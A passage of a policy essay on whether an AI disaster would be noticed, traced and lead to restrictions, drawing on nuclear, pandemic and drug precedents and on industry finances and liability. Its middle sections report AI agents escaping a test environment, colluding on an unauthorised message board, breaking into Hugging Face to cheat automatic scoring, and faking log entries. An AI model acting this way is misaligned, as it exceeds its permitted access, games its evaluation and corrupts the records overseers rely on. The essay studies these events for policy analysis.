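The clearest effect of the 2014 pause was delay. The two bird flu projects that the review group later approved waited more than four years for permission to resume the paused experiments, although their scientists could spend their funding on other work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who led one of the two H5N1 studies, told CIDRAP in 2017 that his team would now propose experiments it couldn't do during the pause. The team had kept studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, using methods that didn't involve live virus. The pause seems to have postponed part of his group's research and shifted effort to a safer part.

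Evidence of this kind covers individual projects, so it can't show how many more papers scientists would have published or how many scientists left the field. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist then at Boston University, described colleagues whose work was in limbo and who had spent a lot of time justifying it. Such uncertainty could well have discouraged younger scientists, but an anecdote is weak evidence that it did.

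Neither pause redirected the field. The lasting change was that, from 2013 onward, some experiments needed extra review before the government would fund them. That requirement remained after both pauses ended and through changes of president, though the 2017 version stopped very little research.

The restrictions since 2025 could have a larger effect because they cover more pathogens and ban some work instead of reviewing it. They have already lasted longer than the voluntary pause. But they rest on an executive order and a policy, and Congress has not put the ban into law, so a later president could withdraw them as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 rules.

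The restrictions are also spreading to work that does not enhance any pathogen. In October 2026, NIH revived a network of scientists who study emerging diseases but barred them from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers say the ban conflicts with the network's mission.

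## Would an AI disaster be seen and traced to AI?

In all six precedents, people found out fairly soon what had gone wrong and which technology was involved. A disaster that nobody notices or can trace seldom becomes a precedent, so anyone judging from the famous cases will overestimate how often disasters bring change.

The exaggeration can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 serious accidents change an industry, and that writers remember all 20 but only 5 of the other 80. Anyone who works from the remembered cases will conclude that 80% of serious accidents (20 out of 25) bring change, when the true figure is 20%.

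Nobody knows the true figure for real technologies. But some disasters that stayed hidden or unexplained at the time are now well known, and they show how such disasters can fail to lead to change.

### Kyshtym, the 1977 influenza and COVID-19

On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years. On the international scale of nuclear accidents, only Chernobyl and Fukushima rank higher. But the plant was in a closed city that was left off public maps, so the accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town. A local newspaper told readers that the glow in the sky was the northern lights. The CIA learned of an accident within a few years and kept quiet about it, and the Soviet government did not admit what had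 happened until 1989.

Swedish instruments exposed the Chernobyl accident within days. Kyshtym was also one of the worst nuclear accidents in history, but almost all of its fallout landed inside the Soviet Union. The public knew nothing about it during the two decades after Kyshtym, when Western utilities ordered most of their reactors.

The influenza of 1977 was easy to detect, but its source was hard to trace. A strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to infect people again, first in China and then in the Soviet Union, and spread around the world. Flu viruses change every year, yet this one was almost identical to samples from about 1950. The most likely explanation is that it had been kept in a freezer and escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Virologists noticed the match within a year, but they could not identify the source, and Soviet and Chinese scientists denied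 responsibility. To most people it was just another flu. It led to no pause in research, and it became a common argument against risky experiments only decades later, during the gain-of-function dispute.

Everybody noticed COVID-19, but scientists still disagree about where it came from. *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to frontier AI development, treats the pandemic as a wasted warning. It argues that even a small chance that research had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 they were continuing around the world almost without restriction. The American ban of July 2026 weakens this example, though it came only after more than six years and a change of government. Doubt about the virus's origin seems to have delayed a response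 and left to chance who would shape it.

These cases can't prove that better information would have brought reform. The Soviet government could have ignored public anger about Kyshtym, and Western companies could have dismissed the accident as a product of Soviet weapons work. The cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude any disaster that is still secret.

### What people would notice

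An AI disaster could be as obvious as Chernobyl or as obscure as the 1977 influenza, depending on the kind of harm.

| Type of harm | What people would see | Records that might exist | Who could deny responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident at a named AI company | Little, unless the harm reached outsiders | The company's logs and those of any victim | The company, which holds most of the evidence |
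| A cyberattack on infrastructure | Power cuts, dry taps or closed petrol stations | The victim's network logs, perhaps an AI company's | The attackers, any government behind them and the model's maker |
| An engineered pathogen | An outbreak that at first looked like any other | The pathogen's genes, orders for DNA, perhaps conversations with a model | Almost everyone involved |
| Slow harm to many users | Scattered personal tragedies or a shift in statistics | Huge numbers of private conversations | The company, by pointing to other causes |

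An AI accident inside a company resembles Kyshtym in that the organisation responsible controls both the site and the evidence. In July 2026, the public learned from OpenAI itself that one of its unreleased models had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A company has much less control over what the public learns once the harm reaches somebody else's computers.

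A cyberattack that stopped an essential service would be obvious within hours, but AI's role in it might not be. An attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and in August nobody had yet confirmed whether the attackers had used AI. The signs were clearer in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, where the attackers changed their code so quickly that they were evidently using AI agents. But AI use will explain less about an attack as it becomes routine, and if nearly every attacker uses AI, people may blame it no more than they blame e-mail for a fraud. If a hostile government was behind the attack, people would probably direct most of their anger at that government.

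An engineered pathogen would be the hardest disaster to trace to AI. Investigators would first have to determine whether it came from nature or a laboratory, which they have not done for COVID-19. They would then have to find out whether the culprit had used an AI model, and the pathogen's genes may not show that. Even if the police caught the culprit and found conversations with a model, the model's developer could argue that the same information was in textbooks.

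Slow harm leaves plenty of records, but its victims are hard to identify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and that 10 in every 100,000 of them normally develop a particular serious mental illness each year, for a total of 10,000 cases. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, there would be 500 more cases, but no doctor could tell which 500 they were, and the total might change by as much in an ordinary year for unrelated reasons. The deformities that thalidomide caused were much easier to notice because they were otherwise so rare.

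Individual cases can still attract attention. *Will there be warning shots?* mentions several in which chatbots flattered and agreed with vulnerable people, who then suffered psychosis or killed themselves. Such a case may be persuasive because the conversation survives and a journalist can print it. But the conversation can't show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

### Why company logs help only sometimes

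Investigators' chances of tracing a disaster to AI depend heavily on where the model runs. Most people use hosted models, which run on a company's servers, so the company can record each request, the model's answer, and the account that sent the request. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that attackers were using its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking campaign, and it disrupted part of the campaign.

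The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Users can remove its safeguards, and no company has a log of what they ask it. Investigators would have to seize the attacker's machines or work from traces on the victim's, and those traces may not show which model the attacker used.

Logs of hosted models also have gaps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants frontier AI development to stop, listed several in August 2026, in the essay that compares the attacks on Ukraine's power grid and Colonial Pipeline. A company may soon delete any conversation that an automatic filter hasn't flagged as dangerous, and a filter that failed to stop a dangerous request may also have failed to flag it. An attacker can spread the work over several accounts and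 models so that no single conversation looks alarming. A company that finds the evidence may prefer to hide it. A competent attacker who expects close monitoring will avoid hosted models, so logs should work best against careless attackers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a fairly easy case for tracing an attack to AI, because the victim was an AI company. The AI models that sorted its security warnings detected the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out the sequence in hours instead of days. They concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried out the entire attack.

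The victim, Hugging Face, had records that showed AI agents were responsible, but not which company's. It considered two possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both were wrong, because the agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards.

Open-weight models make attackers hard to trace, but one also helped Hugging Face investigate the attack. Hugging Face first asked hosted models to examine it, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

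OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. An alert led OpenAI to the agents on July 19, several days after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI then made the connection partly by accident. The programmer Willison (2026) reconstructed the events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

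OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The two companies at first gave different accounts of how the agents got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At the end of July, outsiders still had little information beyond what the companies had published, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share more.

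OpenAI then let two staff from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators matched the messages to the agents that had written and read them, so they could follow a plan as it passed from one agent to another. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

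About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI had initially said that they were looking for answers to their test. Investigators could hardly have described the motive in such detail without the agents' written reasoning.

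The investigators depended heavily on OpenAI, which set the period they could examine, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says every important cut was disclosed. On their first two visits the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, and they revised their findings substantially when OpenAI provided the rest. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how much damage was done. METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to its origins in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

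The evidence was also less reliable than it would be after a reactor accident, because AI agents can tamper with the record of what they did. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also had far too much material to read, so it left most of the analysis to AI agents running on one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

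Attribution succeeded because the victim had unusual expertise, the company responsible kept records and admitted responsibility, and the agents made little effort to deceive people. If an unknown group had run the same attack with an open-weight model, Hugging Face would still have known that AI agents had done it, but nobody would have called to ask about the stolen credentials.

### The dispute over warning shots

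The online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that a major disaster caused by an AI lab would lead to severe restrictions. It rejects the comparison with COVID-19 because most people see a pandemic as a natural event with nobody in particular to blame. An AI lab would be more like the owner of a nuclear plant, and large technology companies are already unpopular. The essay predicts that AI research would have come close to a shutdown if journalists had been able to blame millions of deaths on such a lab. Its main precedent is Three Mile Island, which it says made new reactors uneconomic even though the accident may have killed nobody.

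Three Mile Island gets too much credit for the decline in reactor orders, since utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors years earlier. The accident better supports a narrower claim, that a frightening event at an identifiable plant can quickly turn public opinion against an industry and raise its costs, even without clear victims. Thalidomide supports the essay's wider argument more strongly, because the public knew which product was to blame and a stalled bill soon became law.

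Readers of the essay raised good objections. The United States can prevent meltdowns at home by controlling its own reactors, but a national ban on AI research would leave other countries free to continue. Public anger about nuclear technology also led to far more restrictions on power plants than on weapons, so an AI disaster might lead to limits on consumer products while military work continued. One reader expected a strong response to a large disaster but thought small ones were more likely, because weaker systems would cause them. Another thought a disaster could just as plausibly speed AI up as slow it down.

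MIRI makes the most systematic case for doubting that a warning shot would work. It argues that the event must be likely to happen, and early enough for governments to respond. The event must quickly make a strong impression and surprise people enough to change their minds. People must believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did, and must turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it. A workable policy must also be ready, with advocates in a position to push it.

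MIRI graded several kinds of event as pass, fail or uncertain on each criterion except the last, which depends little on the event. The table summarises MIRI's reasoning.

| Event | Points in its favour | Points against it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped to cause | Horrifying, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI, and a reason to use more AI in medicine |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Gradual and mostly secret, and armed forces like the results |
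| Armed robots that fight or police people | Shocking pictures | People get used to each step, and may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| Much better software for military drones | Might alarm security officials | They may see it mainly as an opportunity |
| A cyberattack on infrastructure | Disrupts daily life, and signs of AI may be fairly easy to detect | Such attacks are becoming familiar, and may increase demand for AI defences |

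MIRI concludes that governments should not wait for a warning shot, because there may well be none that produces an adequate response. An adequate response, for MIRI, means restraints strong enough to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. A disaster that led to much weaker restraints could still redirect AI, for example if they doubled the cost of a new model, as the American rules of 1962 did for drugs.

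The older cases also suggest that an event doesn't need to meet every criterion. The harm from thalidomide emerged slowly, over more than a year. Scientists paused the bird flu experiments even though they had hurt nobody.

A long list of requirements makes success look unlikely even when each requirement is likely to be met. To use invented numbers, if an event had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of seven criteria, it would have only about an 8% chance of meeting all seven. With ten such events, the chance that at least one meets all seven would be about 58%. The real chance would probably be lower, because people may grow used to AI incidents and react less to each new one. MIRI is right to worry about this effect, which matters more for AI than it did for reactors because reactors seldom have serious accidents.

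Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people will recognise a warning only if somebody has already explained the danger to them. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it decides this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers would favour whatever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have accepted a different explanation or lost interest. The early months of the thalidomide disaster were somewhat similar, but the public did not lose interest.

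The writer Gwern Branwen argues more generally that people have to infer that a failure is a warning shot. One person may see a narrow escape where another sees a bug that engineers can fix by next week. Early failures will often look clumsy or even funny, and each one that does no serious harm may persuade people that the danger is small, until they treat such failures as normal. The nuclear industry's record supports him, since operators had ignored or lost similar warnings before both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

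The reactions to the Hugging Face incident fit Branwen's remark quite well. OpenAI called it a warning shot but also argued that models with such abilities could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers did, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident "proves a point we've long believed", that AI safety requires open collaboration and broad access to AI. Each company found support for its own business in the incident. Birkland's later view of focusing events, in which each side gives a disaster the meaning that suits it, predicts this better than his earlier one.

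A disaster could also help engineers make a technology safer even if it changed no votes, as air crashes do. *Will there be warning shots?* doubts that this would work for AI. NASA identified wiring as the probable cause of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, redesigned the spacecraft, and later landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. The essay says AI companies retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without understanding what caused it. OpenAI's investigation went somewhat further, finding that cheating had increased during the training of one of its models and that the training had rewarded it. But OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack, a much less certain explanation than NASA had for the fire.

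Much of the disagreement is about attribution. The case for curtailment depends on everyone being able to see which lab was responsible, which Elmore and MIRI doubt. The prediction of harsh restrictions seems more likely to be right if an accident at a named company has many victims, but the doubters have the better argument for a pandemic or a slow harm. Governments can also act on a weak connection if officials already want to. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that the United States responded to September 11 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

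### How an incident changes opinion

There seems to be no published randomized experiment on how news of an AI incident changes people's views. The closest evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The firm was looking for messages that would persuade people to support AI regulation.

In the first round of Engagious' dial tests with conservatives and liberals, the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the change had a "sizable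 persuasive effect", that many participants were horrified, and that participants no longer dismissed future catastrophes as implausible.

The groups were not a controlled test, and the script changed in other ways between the rounds. For example, the later script acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising. The incident may also have affected participants' beliefs more than their support for regulation, since participants in the first round already supported all six regulations that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

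Most participants had not heard of the incident until Engagious told them about it. International news agencies had reported it within a day of OpenAI's admission, and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), written for the German broadcaster DW, drew on three of them. But unlike the attack on Colonial Pipeline, this one did not stop anything that most people use. It seems that people who follow AI widely noticed it but almost no one else did. If that is typical, an incident of this size can persuade people only if somebody tells them about it.

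Warnings without an incident may have even less effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent statements about the risk of human extinction had increased public interest in regulating AI. This fits the conservatives' reaction to the three executives.

According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who say that AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and 59% now want strict regulation. The second survey took place just after the Hugging Face incident but more than a year and a half after the first survey, and people had many other reasons to become angry about AI in that time. Surveys in early July and early August 2026 would have been a much better test of the incident's effect.

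## Who in the AI industry would pay and who would gain

Public anger hurts an industry financially when it leads to delays, lost customers or legal claims. Delays after Three Mile Island badly hurt utilities with half-built reactors. Airlines lost passengers after September 11 and received public money. An AI company would probably lose less than those utilities did if a new rule delayed its next product. But a rule against selling its existing models could ruin it within months, because AI companies have promised enormous sums to their suppliers.

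### Four industries compared

The table describes reactors as American utilities built them in the 1970s and the other industries as they are now. The entries are typical, but individual projects vary widely.

| | Reactors | Drugs | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from decision to product | Five to more than ten years | Often ten years or more | Months for a new route, years for new aircraft | Months for a model, one to three years for a data centre |
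| Money spent before any revenue | Almost the whole cost of the plant | Over $3.5 billion per new drug, by one estimate | Modest, since airlines can lease aircraft | Very large for data centres, much less for a single model |
| Substitutes | Coal and gas plants | Older drugs, or none | Cars and trains on short trips, almost nothing across oceans | Rival models, older models, open-weight models and human work |
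| Number of firms | Dozens of utilities, four main American manufacturers | Hundreds | Dozens, though four carry most US passengers | Roughly half a dozen |
| Who bears liability | The operator, up to a legal cap | The manufacturer, usually with no cap | The airline and its insurers, with government help after September 11 | Unsettled |

The availability of substitutes probably matters most. Households can't tell nuclear electricity from coal electricity, so utilities could give up reactors without customers noticing. AI customers can easily switch companies, but a business that has rebuilt its work around AI would find it much harder to do without it altogether.

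An accident that people blamed on one AI company would probably send its customers to rivals long before it reduced the overall use of AI. The US military showed how quickly a customer can switch. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since clashing with the company over their military use about three months earlier. The department had reason to exaggerate, since it wanted to show that it could manage without Anthropic.

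### What delay would cost

Delay was ruinous for companies building reactors because interest mounted while the unfinished plant earned nothing. An AI company can keep selling its current models while it waits to train or release the next one, and it can use the computers reserved for training to answer customers' requests. Changing software mid-project is also usually cheaper than rebuilding part of a power plant.

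Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for the second time in September 2026, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI stayed in business, but a pause that a company chooses and can end when it likes costs less than one that a regulator imposes.

Delay is more expensive because models are replaced quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT, its chatbot, in April 2025. Anthropic released three successive versions of Opus, then its most capable model, between May and November 2025. Customers will pay most for a model while it is the best on the market, which may be for only a few months.

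An AI company loses less from a rule that delays its rivals too than from one that delays it alone. If a model would lead the market for six months, a rule that delays only that model by three months halves its maker's lead. If the rule delays every competing model by three months, the lead still lasts six months but starts later. Utilities had no such protection, because interest accumulated on a delayed utility's debt even if other utilities were delayed too.

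A half-built data centre is the closest counterpart to a half-built reactor, because it costs a great deal and earns nothing until it has power. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that without enough computing capacity, Anthropic would have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity elsewhere. Idle chips also lose value as better ones appear. If a chip is useful for five years, a two-year wait for electricity wastes 40% of its life. A reactor that opens two years late can still run for decades. Local opposition to data centres could therefore cost AI companies more than a pause in training.

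### Commitments worth trillions

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres and other items. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's count, divides this into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet has the largest share, at over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion. Nearly half is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, and some payments stretch over 30 years.

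These totals are only a rough guide to AI spending because they include consumer gadgets at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but leave out existing leases and debts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley also arrived at about $3 trillion for a different group of seven companies, including the chip designer Nvidia, on top of $770 billion already on their balance sheets. The two counts overlap heavily, so they can't be added together.

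Anthropic's position is more precarious. Its filing for a stock market listing shows $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, or almost $6 billion a month. Its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). If a regulator ordered Anthropic to stop selling its models for six months, about $35 billion would fall due while it had almost no income.

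Airlines are a better precedent than reactors for a halt in sales. In 2001 they had little money tied up in unfinished projects, but they still had to pay for aircraft and staff while passengers stayed home, and they soon needed federal aid.

Oracle also has little room for a bad year. In its 2026 financial year, it spent $174 on buildings and equipment for every $100 its operations brought in, according to The Next Web (2026). Its credit rating was one notch above junk, and it planned to raise another $45–50 billion. Alphabet and Meta also now spend more cash than they bring in, but both are very profitable and could recover by building less. A fall in demand for AI would therefore threaten Oracle and Anthropic well before it threatened Alphabet.

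The same commitments give many other companies a reason to keep Anthropic going. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from a financial newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors, uses suppliers' filings to trace some of these commitments. Anthropic's two largest suppliers of computing are Google and Amazon, which also compete with it. Anthropic also rents computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed debt used to finance some of the chips Anthropic leases. Musk also runs SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok. If Anthropic collapsed, Grok might gain customers, but SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in rent.

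These companies, their lenders and their landlords would all have reason to oppose a long halt. But past spending protects a technology only while customers want it, as the cancelled American reactors showed. Companies can also leave some AI contracts before paying the full amount. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is never committed to paying much more than $3.75 billion at a time.

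Heavy commitments therefore make a company fragile if it loses its customers, but give it powerful allies if it keeps them and faces only a hostile regulator. The second situation seems more likely after an AI accident, because many customers would still need AI even if they feared it.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not seem to have slowed the spending. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gave a total in July, the month of the incident, that was lower than the October count. The two counts may not cover the same items, and companies may have negotiated some contracts before the break-in. Still, investors who saw the incident as a serious threat to AI would probably not have encouraged companies to sign so many new contracts.

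### Who would profit from fear

Fossil-fuel companies could profit from fear after Chernobyl because they sold a direct substitute for nuclear power. No single industry is in the same position with AI. Publishers, unions and rival AI companies are the most likely counterparts, but their interests differ from those of fossil-fuel companies.

Publishers mostly want payment. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles without permission, but in 2024 News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, licensed its articles to OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books. Unlike a coal company when a reactor closes, a publisher with a licence loses income if the AI company stops operating.

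Unions want to protect jobs and mostly try to control how employers use AI. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went further in 2024 by supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. Because the bill had nothing to do with actors' work, the union's support is the closest parallel to the attacks on nuclear power by British miners' MPs after Chernobyl, though the actors may also have been worried about catastrophes.

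Rival AI companies have the clearest opportunity to profit, because they sell the nearest substitute. Musk supported SB 1047 while he was suing OpenAI, which opposed it. But he had warned about the dangers of AI for about ten years, and the bill would have covered his own company, so rivalry is not the only plausible motive.

Most of the large, publicly known political donations over AI rules came from inside the industry. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports safeguards. Anthropic may believe in the rules, but it may also expect them to cost its rivals more. Nobody seems to have studied donations over AI rules as closely as Makarin and colleagues studied those from fossil-fuel companies.

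Companies that sell computer security would also profit from fear, and they have good reason to ask governments to spend more on cyber defence. But many of their products use AI, so they have very little reason to support a halt. After a cyberattack, they could have more influence than publishers or unions, because officials would need their help immediately.

### Large firms, small firms and free models

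Strict rules could also help the biggest AI companies by keeping out smaller ones. If a safety programme cost $50 million a year whatever a company's size, it would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual sales and half of revenue at one with $100 million. This effect explains Thomas's finding that the American drug rules of 1962 hurt small firms far more than large ones.

Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting small developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that makers of such models have extra duties. A threshold like this spares a small company until it tries to compete with the leaders, when it has to pay the full cost at once. Few companies can afford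 to compete at that level anyway, so strict rules would more likely keep a new competitor out than drive an existing one away.

Open-weight models and foreign developers limit what such rules can achieve. Customs officers can stop an unapproved drug at the border, but anyone can copy a published model in hours, and its maker cannot recall it. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. If American rules made models from OpenAI and Anthropic much worse or more expensive, some customers would switch to models like GLM-5.2, and the rules would change who supplies AI more than how much of it people use.

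Open-weight models would only partly escape regulation. Running a large model takes expensive computers even when its weights are free, so many businesses rent it from a hosting company, which a government can regulate. Training the next generation of open-weight models also takes large data centres. A strict rule could therefore slow the development of future models while doing little about those already published.

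### Who would pay for the harm

Kierans and colleagues explain that in the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a reactor owner's liability for radiation damage at the most insurance available to the nuclear industry. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Victims can expect quick payment up to that amount, but the damage could exceed it.

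The shared pool gives every reactor owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety. AI companies have no such pool, and one would be harder to design because there are so few of them. If six companies each promised $1 billion, the pool would total $6 billion, which is about what Anthropic pays its suppliers in a month. That would be far too little to compensate the victims of a pandemic.

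For now, courts will decide who pays for harm from AI, mostly under laws written for other purposes. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, an attack he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public of only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

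Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair competition, partly by misleading people about safety, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a whole community. Individual victims would have small claims because the incident did little direct harm, but the nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to remove a danger before anyone is badly hurt.

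The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million users whom OpenAI had misled, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order restricting how OpenAI trains its models might cost it more than the penalties.

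Such cases can take many years. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a public nuisance case over lead paint in old California homes, nineteen years after it began. A final judgment against OpenAI could come after people have stopped using the models involved.

Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced the first state lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users. At least eight other states are also suing OpenAI over such harm, Boone reports. Florida is suing both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. If courts apply strict liability to AI models, AI companies would have to pay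 for some accidents they could not reasonably have prevented.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pointing to the rest of the industry would be a weak defence against a negligence claim. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court held the owner responsible because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a court could find the whole AI industry's usual precautions inadequate.

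Insurers are already trying to limit their exposure. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover ordinary businesses when somebody sues them over an injury or damage, according to the law firm Fenwick. The exclusion's definition covers any trained system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected most types of insurance to adopt some version quickly, though nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be.

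The exclusions would hurt AI companies' customers first. A hospital or law firm that cannot insure its use of a chatbot may use it less, or ask the developer to cover its losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already promised some customers unlimited compensation for such losses, and that the company warns in its stock market filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. As insurers withdraw, more of the risk may fall on a few developers, some of which already face very large bills.

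Some people in insurance want to keep covering AI risks. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broadly excluding AI from policies would cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Ross (2026) describes Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's of London that sells cover for AI risks. Testudo could profit from fear of AI, but only while businesses kept using AI.

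The older cases suggest that a shortage of insurance need not stop a technology. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited claims, and the government insured airlines against terrorism after September 11. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, already wants policymakers to help build an AI insurance market that speeds up adoption. Kierans and colleagues would cap liability for developers that obtained a safety certificate. Without such a condition, a cap would mainly move the cost of a disaster from the company to its victims or taxpayers.

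### Policing one another

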